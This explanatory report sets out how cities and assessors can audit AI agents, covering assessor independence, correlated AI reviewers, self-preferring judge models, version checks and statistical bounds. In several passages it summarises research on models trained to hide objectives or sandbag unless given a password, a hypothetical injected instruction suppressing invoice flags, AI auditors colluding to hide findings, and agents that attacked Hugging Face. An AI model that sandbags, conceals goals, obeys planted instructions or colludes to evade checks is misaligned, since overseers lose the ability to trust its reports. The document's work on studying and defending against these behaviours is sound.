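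The report should then list the failures. A list of the 18 failures in 600 runs, with the cause of each where the firm knows it and any repair it made, is much more useful than "The agent passed 97% of tests". For incidents in daily operation, the firm should give the dates when the incident happened, when the firm found it and when it told the people affected. It can do this even when names have to stay secret. Anthropic's October report names none of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, but dates and counts would seldom expose those weaknesses.

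Readers also need to know exactly which version the firm tested. The models in Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents ran without the safeguards included in its released models. The company later checked the three incidents it had studied in depth and found that one released model's safeguards would have blocked all three, while those of the company's automatic mode for coding would have blocked two. Someone who knew only the model's name could therefore think the tested system was safer than it was, or the released one more dangerous than it is.

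Finally, the firm can publish data that others can reanalyse. Suppose it reports six wrongful refusals among 600 test claims, or 1%. With the result for every claim, a tenants' association might discover that all six were among the 60 claims that included a landlord's letter, a 10% failure rate for that group. Invented claims are easy to publish because they contain no real household's income. The firm should withhold some for later tests, since developers could otherwise train the next version on the answers.

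Partial data can also help. Anthropic released the full transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, so anyone can dispute the company's interpretation of the model's behaviour. But readers still have to trust its account of the search of 481 million other transcripts.

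## Choosing an outside assessor and judging its independence

A city that doesn't want to rely on the software firm's own tests can have an outside assessor examine the subsidy agent. If the software firm chooses and pays the assessor, the assessor knows it may lose the next contract if its report is harsh.

### Factories that could no longer choose their auditors

The best evidence on how much an assessor's independence matters comes from pollution control. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report a two-year experiment they ran with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India. Gujarat's highly polluting plants had to submit an audit every year, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $500), but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of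 a textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a new auditing arrangement. Each of these plants got an auditor by lottery, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

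Under the old arrangement, in which plants chose their own auditors, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. The new arrangement reduced such false readings by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time, and the same firm reported more honestly about the plants that had not chosen it, so a better choice of firms can't explain the improvement.

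The plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. Part of it was due to a few extreme readings in the comparison group, and the effect shrank to 0.11 when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This pattern arose because honest audits changed behaviour where the regulator was likely to act on the report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than half.

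The experiment can't show which of the changes caused the results, because every plant in the new arrangement got all of them. But reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the bonus mattered. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without repeat checks, auditors could take the higher fee without reporting accurately, and without the lottery, they could still win customers by being known for leniency.

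### What carries over to AI

The same conflict of interest arises with AI agents, since a software firm that can choose among five assessors has an incentive to pick the most lenient one. Repeat checks might work better for AI agents than for factories, because a second team can run the same claims on a stored copy of the same version of the agent, whereas a factory's waste water changes between visits. If the assessor tested 300 claims, the second team could repeat 60 of them.

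The measurements are harder to carry over to AI decisions. Sulphur dioxide has a unit, a standard instrument and a legal limit, but no instrument shows whether a refusal letter explains a decision. If an honest assessor uses a poor test, a second team that repeats it will confirm the poor result. Paying assessors for accuracy would then reward them for agreeing with each other.

Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. An audit there took about a day per visit, so changing auditors each year added little work. An AI assessor may need weeks to understand a system. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when they need more time to learn what they are auditing. Gujarat's regulator could shut plants down, whereas most developers of advanced AI submit to outside assessment voluntarily. Brundage and colleagues warn that assessors may soften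 their findings because they need the developer's cooperation to see its next model.

For the subsidy agent, a city could copy much of the Gujarat arrangement. The city's purchasing department shouldn't choose the assessor, because it recommended the agent and would be embarrassed if the agent failed. The council's audit committee could draw a name from a list of qualified assessors and pay a fixed fee. The supplier could contribute to the fee through the contract price, as long as it had no say in choosing the assessor.

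### Safeguards, and how much an audit can promise

Brundage and colleagues argue that an assessor's fee must not depend on its findings, but that this alone doesn't ensure independence. They also want public disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between assessors and AI companies, and a strict separation of auditing from consulting. Lead auditors should own no shares in the company they audit, and no single client should provide so much revenue that the assessor can't afford to lose it. Other industries often set that limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees, which may be too strict for a field with so few clients.

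They list insurers, regulators, large customers and an industry-wide levy as other possible sources of payment, but recommend none of them yet because there is little evidence on how well each works. They see insurers as natural candidates, since an insurer loses money if it misjudges a risk. That argument is weaker for the subsidy agent, because a household that is wrongly refused €400 and never sues costs the insurer nothing.

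An assessor can also lose its independence when no money is involved. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. The law professor Lilian Edwards calls this "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, worries that auditors will befriend the staff, but he also insists that they need access to people more than to documents. Both concerns are reasonable, so an assessor should spend time with the developer's engineers but rotate the staff it assigns every year or two.

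Even a fully independent assessor can offer only as much assurance as its time and access allow. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels to describe how confident readers can be in an audit's conclusions. They also give rough estimates of the costs for companies that develop the most advanced models.

| Level | Duration | Cost | What it can still miss | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
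| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Anything the company conceals; the assessor takes most of its statements on trust | Disclosure of conflicts of interest |
| 2, moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | Waiting periods, several sources of revenue, published terms |
| 3, high | Several years | Several million a year | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Someone other than the audited company pays |
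| 4, very high | Continuous | Several million a year | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several separately chosen teams, probably with government involvement |

A level 3 audit could establish with great confidence that a company's safeguards are poor, so a high level doesn't mean that the system is good. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only level 1 immediately achievable. They recommended it as the minimum for advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

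A city agent is a much smaller system, but the levels still help a city judge an assessor's offer. A three-week audit that "found no evidence" of wrongful refusals has mostly shown that any problem isn't glaring. Cities that use the same agent could also share an audit. If an audit of the subsidy agent cost $400,000, few cities would pay for it alone, but 40 cities could split it for $10,000 each.

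### Grading control and shared components

None of these rules covers technical dependence. An assessor with no financial ties to the supplier may still use an AI reviewer built on the same model as the subsidy agent. If that model can't read letters from landlords, the reviewer will miss the agent's resulting errors. This is a shared-cause failure, in which two systems fail because of a component they share.

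Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore grade independence from 0 to 3 on separate scales.

| Grade | Who controls the assessor | What the assessor's AI shares with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | Model and version, instructions, safeguards, tools and hosting |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation and reporting line | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but not the model version |
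| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited party hires and pays | At most a cloud provider |
| 3 | An assessor that a third party, such as a regulator or insurer, appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No component that learned from data; the assessor also gets its data by a separate route |

A third scale grades the evidence by who could have altered it unnoticed. The whole audit gets the lowest of the three grades, because someone who wants an undeserved good report needs to defeat only one safeguard. Even an assessor that a regulator appoints gets 0 overall if it runs the agent's own model. If either side won't disclose which model it uses, the grade for shared components can't exceed 1. A check that a person repeats by hand gets a 3 for shared components, because the person shares none of those listed.

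### How often two reviewers miss the same fault

Suppose the agent misses a fault with probability p₁ and the assessor misses it with probability p₂. If their misses were independent, both would miss it with probability p₁ × p₂. Otherwise, the difference between the true joint probability and p₁ × p₂ is the covariance of the two misses. Their correlation ρ is this covariance divided by the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of an event with probability p is √(p(1 − p)). Rearranging gives:

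probability that both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If an outside assessor and another reviewer each miss 10% of faults, the share they both miss is 0.01 + 0.09ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. That share is 1% if their misses are independent and 5.5% if the correlation is 0.5. At a correlation of 1, they miss the same 10%, so the assessor catches no faults that the other reviewer missed.

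The same idea explains the earlier formula for how many independent opinions a panel of reviewers provides. Suppose n reviewers each miss a fault with probability p, and every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of the number of misses is the sum of n individual variances, p(1 − p) each, and n(n − 1) covariances, ρp(1 − p) each. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

p(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n

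For m independent reviewers, the variance would be p(1 − p) ÷ m. Setting this equal to the variance for n reviewers with pairwise correlation ρ gives m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how many independent votes a panel of nine language models from seven families provided. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, on 1,000 items that 100 people had also labelled. With an average correlation (ρ) of 0.39, the panel provided 9 / (1 + 8ρ) = 2.18 independent votes. Ghanem and Al-Bander round this to two votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44.

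The panel got 72.0% of the items right, while its best member alone got 71.8%. On two other sets of items, the best single model beat the panel. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time. An audit team shouldn't assume that its own reviewers' correlation is 0.44, because the models were judging sentences rather than auditing, and some were older, such as GPT-4o. But using reviewers from seven companies clearly doesn't make their opinions independent.

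Engineers knew of a version of this problem long before language models. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which different people wrote 27 programs to the same specification. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

### An audit of an invoice-checking agent

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply their grades to an imagined agent that compares invoices with orders and delivery receipts and flags discrepancies. They consider four faults: a supplier hides an instruction in a note to stop the agent from flagging an invoice; someone submits a duplicate invoice with altered payment details; an operator rewrites the log afterwards; and the agent and an AI auditor secretly coordinate to suppress a finding.

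In the first audit, an internal team uses a second agent from the same model family and the provider's ordinary logs. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that 90% of the faults the first agent misses have a cause that makes the second miss them too. Of 100 such faults, the second agent catches none of those 90 and 9.9 of the other ten. They also assume that an internal team reports only 60% of what it catches, so it reports 5.9 of the 100.

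In the second audit, an external firm uses another vendor's model, fixed-rule checks and protected records. Only 5 of every 100 misses are assumed to have a shared cause. The firm catches 85.9 of the other 95 and reports 90% of those, or 77.3.

| Audit | Grades (control, components, evidence) | Hidden instruction found and reported | Worst result for any of the four faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model family, ordinary logs | 1, 0, 1 | 5.9% | 0% |
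| External firm, same model family | 2, 0, 2 | 8.9% | 8.9% |
| Internal team, separate technology | 1, 3, 3 | 51.6% | 51.6% |
| External firm, separate technology | 2, 3, 3 | 77.3% | 77.3% |
| Regulator's assessor, separate technology | 3, 3, 3 | 85.9% | 85.9% |
| Regulator's assessor, separate technology, ordinary logs | 3, 3, 1 | 85.9% | 0% |

The internal team's 5.9% applies only to the two faults it could see, the hidden instruction and the duplicate invoice. It finds none of the rewritten logs or secret coordination, because ordinary logs contain no trace of them. Its worst result across all four faults is therefore 0%, and the fair comparison is with the external firm's worst result, 77.3%.

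Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed the miss rate, the shares of common causes and the reporting rates, and the results are calculated from those assumptions. Nobody planted faults in a real agent and counted how many each team found. The calculation also leaves out false alarms and anything the human auditors would find on their own.

### How far the figures depend on the assumptions

When Ghanem and Al-Bander varied the share of common causes from 80% to 95% and the share of its catches that the internal team reports from 40% to 80%, the 5.9% ranged from 2.0% to 15.7%. The external firm's 77.3% is just as sensitive to the assumption that using several vendors' models makes the reviewers nearly independent, even for faults that fixed rules can't detect. If the models share as many failures as Kohli's judges did, the figure drops to 45.8%. The internal team's worst result stays at zero throughout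 because it follows from the logs alone.

In the model, adding reviewers from the same family soon stops helping, but this result needs more caution than the percentages. With a miss rate of 10% and 90% common causes, 9% of all faults escape however many reviewers the city hires. Taiko Toeda, who replicated the calculations, pointed out that correlations between pairs of reviewers can't establish that such a minimum exists. A correlation of 0.44 fits a model in which every reviewer always misses certain faults, but it also fits one in which some faults are merely harder to find than others. Nine reviewers would miss 4.6% of faults in the first model and 0.9% in the second. Finding out which model is closer to the truth would require testing three or more reviewers on the same faults.

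The grades also work poorly as pass marks. Ghanem and Al-Bander provisionally suggest a minimum of 2 on every scale for high-risk systems. An audit that just meets this minimum scores 45.8% in their model. The internal team with separate technology scores higher, at 51.6%, but fails because its control grade is 1. Their stricter minimum for safety-critical systems has the same problem. A 2 for control and a 2 for components don't represent equal protection, so a strong grade on one scale can outweigh a weak grade on another. They call the minimums placeholders and require auditors to publish all three grades.

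Taking the lowest grade is still better than averaging. Across all 64 combinations of grades, averaging overrated the audit in 92% of cases, compared with 27% for taking the lowest grade. Both percentages come from the same model, but the problem with averaging is clear without it, because a high grade for the appointment can offset a low grade for a useless log.

### Models that prefer their own answers

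Assessors increasingly use language models to mark an agent's work, for example to decide whether 300 refusal letters explain the refusal. These models may miss the same faults the agent misses, and may favour text that resembles their own.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 medical questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers, with no indication of which model had written each one. The researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average. The difference was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, at almost three places, and the smallest was about a third of a place.

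A model may rank its own answers highly because they are good, so the study measures bias by comparing the rank a model gives its own answer with the ranks other models give the same answer. Claude Opus 5 ranked its answers above 99.4% of the competing ones, but the other models also usually ranked them first, so it placed them only about one rank too high by this measure. Revealing which model wrote each answer reduced the average bias slightly, which suggests that the models respond to style rather than to a label. The study shows that models tend to rank their own answers higher than other models do, but it can't yet show which rankings are right because doctors have not finished reviewing the answers.

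Models from the same family favoured the family's two answers by a similar 1.27 places. That average includes each model's ranking of its own answer, so it can't show whether a model also favours other models in its family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) addresses this by using judges that never mark their own output, and warns that simple comparisons can confuse favouritism with real differences in quality.

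Giving judges detailed criteria doesn't eliminate self-preference. Ansari and colleagues found about the same bias with and without a list of criteria, and *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) also found it among judges that worked through detailed criteria. Not every judge favours its own family, though. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), judges from the Gemma and LLaMA families favoured smaller models of their own family by 3.8 and 2.6 percentage points, but a Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on its own family's models.

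Since the direction and size of a judge's bias vary, the city should have the assessor check the model it uses as a judge. A model from another family and two caseworkers could mark 50 of the same letters. If the assessor's judge accepts 45 and the others accept about 30, the city shouldn't rely on the judge's marks for the remaining 250.

### Are there enough qualified outsiders?

All this assumes that the city can find a competent assessor. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised non-profits and government institutes employ only a few hundred people full-time to evaluate the most advanced AI. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because auditors cannot check the work of a role missing from their own team.

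That shortage is a serious problem for anyone examining the internals of a leading model, but less so for anyone checking the subsidy agent. A benefits caseworker, a software engineer, a security tester and a statistician could check most of what matters to households without ever having trained a large model. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor hire specialists for the rest and take responsibility for the whole audit. People who recently left an AI company could help with narrow technical questions, but not lead the work.

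Scarcity does weaken the Gujarat remedy, because choosing an assessor by lottery changes little when there are only three firms and they all depend on the same few clients. Lowering the standard for assessors to get more firms would be worse. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. If the city relied on an incompetent assessor's certificate and dismissed its caseworkers, households would be worse off than with no certificate.

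An external firm that uses the agent's own model is less independent than it looks. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that replacing the internal team with such a firm raises the share of hidden instructions found from 5.9% to only 8.9%, while giving the internal team separate technology and better records raises it to 51.6%. These figures don't show that the city can do without outsiders. They assume that an internal team reports 60% of its findings regardless of what they are, whereas in a real organisation the most embarrassing findings are the least likely to be reported. They also leave out the possibility that an experienced auditor at the external firm opens the original bill and sees what both AI systems missed.

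The most useful question for a prospective assessor is therefore which checks its people and fixed rules will perform without a language model. A short program can recalculate every subsidy from the household's income and bill. It costs little and doesn't use the agent's model, but it may use the same data. If the program and the agent both treat yearly incomes in the register as monthly, they will calculate the same wrong amount, so the assessor should also compare 50 households' payslips with the register.

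Suppose the city receives three offers, all with good-quality records. The percentages again come from the model and are meant only for comparing the offers.

| Offer | Control | Components | Lower of the two | Hidden instructions found and reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit firm that the supplier pays, with an AI reviewer on the agent's model | 2 | 0 | 0 | 8.9% |
| City's internal audit department, with other vendors' models, fixed rules and separate data | 1 | 3 | 1 | 51.6% |
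| Regulator's assessor that won't name its model | 3 | 1 | 1 | 29.0% |

The audit firm is the weakest choice, although it is the only one a supplier could advertise as an "independent external audit" without involving the regulator. The internal department and the regulator's assessor have the same overall grade for opposite reasons. Before choosing between them, the city should ask the assessor again which model it uses. If the model and tools come from a different vendor, the assessor's components grade rises to 2 and its figure to 50.9%, about level with the internal department, and neither the supplier nor the city would control what it reports.

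## Testing an agent from outside

After appointing an assessor, the city has to give the assessor a requirement to test. Suppose the council is worried about leaks and requires that no letter contain another household's personal data. Before the first run, the city and the assessor agree on what counts as a violation (a neighbour's name, for example, but not the name of the street), how many violations would be too many, and how many claims to test.

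### Confirming the version

An assessor can spend a month testing one version of an agent while households deal with another. The software firm may install an update halfway through, or the developer of the underlying model may change how it runs the model without changing its name. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that such ordinary operations can change what customers receive even though the provider considers it the same model. *API-TAIL* (2026) also cites studies that found outright deception, with companies misstating which model they were reselling.

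Several methods can identify a model from its answers. LLMmap, for example, distinguished 42 versions with over 95% accuracy using eight carefully chosen questions. Another method, in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), compares the service with a trusted copy of the model. For each prompt, the assessor collects one answer from the service and several from the copy, then records where the service's answer ranks among the others. If both are the same model, the ranks spread evenly. Because it requires a trusted copy, this method works only for models with downloadable weights (the numbers a model learned in training). A mismatch can't show which component changed or whether anyone intended the change, as *Ventor-QTest* (2026) notes.

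For the subsidy agent, the assessor can run the same 300 claims on the first, second and last days. If six decisions differ between the first two days, that is probably the agent's normal variation. If 30 differ on the last day, something has changed, and the assessor has to find out when. This check can't prove that the tested copy is the one that writes to real households, so the assessor also needs the supplier's version records and some reason to believe them.

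### What each kind of access allows

| Access | What the assessor gets | What it could settle about the leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Permission to send claims and read the letters | Whether leaks happen, and with which kinds of claims |
| Deployment records | The agent's instructions, logs, tool calls and stored documents | Whether a neighbour's name came from the bill or from the income register |
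| White-box | The model's weights and internal activity, and permission to train it further | Whether the model memorised households' data in training; whether further training would undo its safeguards |
| Internal documents | Training data, source code, design decisions and the developer's own test results | Whether the firm ever tested bills that cover several households |

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argued that auditors need more than black-box access, which outside audits of the leading models mainly relied on at the time. An assessor with only this access can try a tiny share of all possible inputs, so unusual failures stay hidden. The assessor also can't tell whether a harmless answer came from the model or from a filter behind it. And a developer who knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying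 fault.

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) called black-box access the minimum for an informative audit. It provides direct evidence about the system being audited, and it works regardless of the system's internal design. The two papers are compatible, since black-box access can be necessary for an audit and still be too little to answer some questions.

How much an investigator can learn about the cause of a failure depends on their access to the agent. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes a hypothetical financial firm whose AI agent starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can compare logs, instructions and stored documents, and may find that someone tampered with a document. Only the model's developer can check whether the behaviour came from the training data. A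 regulator that sees only the agent's answers can establish that the advice was bad, but has to guess at the cause.

Contracts should list the items an assessor will receive, because the usual labels for access are ambiguous. Casper and colleagues use "grey-box access" to mean a partial view of the model's internals, while Dehghantanha and Homayoun use it to mean the deployer's logs and instructions, without any view of the internals. An assessor that was promised the logs and instructions but received only a partial view of the internals could not trace a leak.

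*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats information and time as separate from access to the model. Two outside evaluators had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Limits on the number of requests can be just as restrictive. If the supplier lets the assessor send 100 claims a day, a test with 3,000 claims takes a month.

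### Searching for planted faults

Researchers can measure how much access helps auditors by planting a fault in a model and asking them to find it without telling them what it is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training scored answers, and to conceal this. The three teams that could study the model's weights and training data discovered the hidden objective, while a fourth team with only black-box access did not. One team's failure doesn't prove that access made the difference, but the result fits the 2024 argument.

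Auditors did much worse in a harder game. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied models that sandbag, meaning they deliberately do worse on a test than they could. One team prepared five models. Two underperformed unless the input contained a password, and the other three were normal models to which the team had given misleading habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team of three or four people spent 160 person-hours examining the models, using black-box methods and measurements of their internal activity. It missed one sandbagging model and wrongly identified all three normal ones as sandbagging.

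In a second phase of 80 person-hours, the team could also train the models. Training on a single worked example restored the hidden ability, which exposed the model the team had missed. But training also improved some of the normal models, and the team finished with two correct verdicts out of five, the same score it would have got by accusing every model of hiding an ability.

People can't play such games twice, because they know the answer after the first time. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore used an AI investigator, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, to examine 56 models. Each model was trained to show one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess it. One behaviour was giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. The investigator had 16 attempts per model with each set of tools, and could name ten suspicions per attempt.

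| Search | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden objective, four teams | Weights and training data for three teams, black-box for one | The three found it, the fourth didn't |
| Sandbagging, one team, first phase | Black-box and internal activity | 1 of 5 models classified correctly |
| Sandbagging, same team, second phase | The same, plus further training | 2 of 5 |
| AuditBench, all models | Chat only | Found in 35.5% of attempts |
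| AuditBench, all models | Chat and the best black-box tool | 58.0% |
| AuditBench, easiest group of models | Chat only | 40.2% |
| AuditBench, easiest group | Chat and a white-box tool (average of five) | 46.9% |
| AuditBench, easiest group | Chat and the best black-box tool | 86.6% |
| AuditBench, hardest group | Average of all sets of tools | 22.2% |

The best black-box tool used a second model to write many varied texts for the suspect model to continue. It may have beaten the white-box tools because they produce long, noisy output, from which the investigator often failed to draw the right conclusion. A more skilled investigator might do better, so the result may not contradict the 2024 argument, although it seems to. The black-box tool also needs control over the raw text that the model receives, which the subsidy agent's claim form doesn't give anyone. The comparison shows that white-box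 access is of little use to an assessor who can't interpret what it reveals.

A missed fault should count against an assessor only if the model had that fault. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 smaller models from the AuditBench collection against standards set in advance. Only seven clearly showed the behaviour they were supposed to have.

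The city's assessor has an easier job than these teams because it already knows what a violation looks like, but it can still use their method. The software firm could prepare a second copy of the agent that leaks a neighbour's name in one letter in 100, and the city could give the assessor both copies without saying which is which. In 3,000 letters, the altered copy would produce about 30 leaks. If the assessor finds none of them, its clean result for the real agent is very weak evidence that the agent doesn't leak names. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calls for the same kind of control and reports that laboratories almost never publish the results of such controls.

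### How much a clean result shows

The calculation that let 300 clean decisions support "below 1%" works for any number of letters. If each of n letters independently has a probability p of containing a leak, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the 3/n rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting operations with no complications.

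| Letters without a leak | 95% upper bound | Leaks this still allows among 2,000 letters a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 20 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 a day |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 every five days |

A run of 3,000 clean trials supports the claim that the leak rate is below 0.1%, which still allows up to two leaks a day in one city and 80 a day in 40 cities. These are upper limits, and the true number may be zero. Smaller tests provide very little information about rare faults. Kaur calculates that if the true rate is 0.1%, a test with 520 cases has a 59% chance of finding nothing.

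If one of the 3,000 test letters contains a leak, the upper bound rises to about 0.16%, or three leaks a day. If the software firm repairs the fault and asks for another test, the assessor needs 3,000 new claims, because the repaired agent is a new version and the firm has seen the old claims.

The calculation also assumes that the assessor recognises every leak. A program can search each letter for the names, addresses and incomes of other households, but it could miss a phrase like "the family on the second floor". If a check catches only a share s of the leaks, the upper bound becomes 3/(n × s). In the city's invented month, caseworkers caught 14% of planted errors. If the assessor caught leaks at the same rate, finding none in 3,000 letters would give an upper bound of only 0.7%, or 14 leaks a day.

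The bound also doesn't cover kinds of claims that are missing from the test. Suppose 10% of real claims come with a bill for a whole building, which lists all the neighbours, but the assessor's invented claims all have single-household bills. The agent could then pass with 3,000 clean letters and still leak data in all of the 200 letters it sends each day about claims with whole-building bills. The simplest remedy is to draw test claims at random from last year's real ones and replace the personal details.

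### Why similar cases count for less

If a tester reaches 3,000 trials by writing 100 claims and having a program produce 30 versions of each with different names and amounts, the extra versions add little information. An agent that handles one version of a claim correctly will probably handle the other 29 correctly too. The formula for the independent opinions of a panel of reviewers also applies here, with versions in place of reviewers.

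If the results of the 30 versions have a correlation of only 0.1, the assessor has to divide the number of trials by the design effect, 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9, which leaves an effective number of about 770 trials. The upper bound then rises from 0.1% to about 0.4%, which allows eight leaks a day instead of two. If all versions of a claim always give the same result, the effective number is only 100, and the bound is about 3%, or 60 leaks a day. Kaur warns that putting the effective number into the formula for the bound gives only a rough figure.

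Results on related test questions can be highly correlated. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of maintenance advice, contains about 45 questions for each underlying rule. Results on questions from the same rule had a correlation of about 0.9, which reduced the effective sample by a factor of around 40 (the design effect), to about 130 questions. For a model that got 75% right, accounting for this correlation raised the margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

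When a test finds no violations, all the results are the same, so the assessor can't use them to estimate the correlation within each group of versions. The assessor can instead use the correlation from another outcome, such as wrong amounts, or assume the worst and count each group as one trial. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes a correction for tests in which results vary. It falls between counting every version as a separate trial and counting each group as one, depending on how closely the results in each group agree.

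Running the same claim repeatedly helps measure consistency, but it causes the same problem when an assessor counts the runs as separate trials. Kaur discusses Anthropic's report on its older model Claude 2, which gave harmful answers to four of 328 prompts. The company had sampled five answers per prompt, so the share of prompts that led to a harmful answer is known, but the share of all answers that were harmful isn't. The second figure would matter more to users, who receive individual answers.

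### Pairs of claims that differ in one respect

The council also wants to know whether the agent treats foreign surnames differently. Comparing refusal rates among real households can't settle this, because the groups may differ in income or housing. Pairs of invented claims that differ only in the surname can. Suppose the assessor sends 2,000 such pairs, in random order and mixed with other claims:

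| | Foreign surname approved | Foreign surname refused |
|---|---|---|
| Local surname approved | 1,700 | 55 |
| Local surname refused | 25 | 220 |

In 1,920 pairs, both claims got the same decision, so they provide no evidence of unequal treatment. The evidence is in the other 80. If the surname made no difference, those 80 should divide about equally, but 55 went in favour of the local surname and 25 in favour of the foreign one. McNemar's test compares the two numbers, b and c:

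(|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c) = (30 − 1)² ÷ 80 ≈ 10.5

A result above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, and one of 10.5 or more about once in 800 tests. The approval rates, 87.75% and 86.25%, differ by 1.5 percentage points (30 ÷ 2,000). If the assessor ignored the pairing and treated these rates as coming from unrelated claims, a gap this large would arise by chance about 16% of the time, and the assessor would probably dismiss it.

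Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, used this method on 14 language models. They wrote four pairs of applications for each of 6,006 real job advertisements, or 24,024 pairs. The applications in each pair differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or white Americans. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, favoured the white-sounding name in 953 pairs and the Black-sounding one in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. The result held when the researchers grouped the four pairs for each advertisement to account for their similarity. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black-sounding names and four showed no clear difference. An assessor therefore can't assume that last year's result, or even the direction of the bias, still applies after the supplier changes the model.

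How an assessor sets up a test can affect the result as much as the candidates' names do. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five models 40,726 requests about jobs, loans and emergency patients. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a reliable difference. When the models ranked four candidates, the advantage of being listed first was at least as large as any demographic effect the researchers measured. The models always declared a tie when the four applications differed only in the name, but this is poor evidence of fairness because they did the same when only a hobby differed.

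Vohra and Ravikiran also planted biases of known size to see whether their method would find them. It recovered a large one almost exactly (0.48 for a planted 0.50) but couldn't reliably detect the smallest. In one additional test, Black names seemed to do 0.32 worse until the researchers noticed that the two groups of names had been paired with different applications. On the same applications, the gap was 0.01. They recommend that every audit use several question formats, a planted bias, and a check that the groups are comparable.

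An assessor of the subsidy agent should compare more than approvals, because the agent may approve both claims in a pair but ask one household for an extra document, delaying its payment by two weeks. *AgentFairBench* (2026) measures agents' requests for information for this reason. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) compares the reasons for refusal as well as the decisions, using 8,373 matched pairs built from real American mortgage applications. Real applications also help with another weakness of surname tests. Both claims in a surname test have the same address, so comparing them cannot show whether the agent disadvantages a neighbourhood where many immigrants live.

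### Reading more records than people can read

If the agent looked up the wrong household before reaching a correct decision, its outputs alone can't show the mistake. Somebody has to read the records to find it, and there may be far too many for people to read. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how an outside team dealt with this problem. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR employees and a contractor from another research organisation examined what the agents had done and why.

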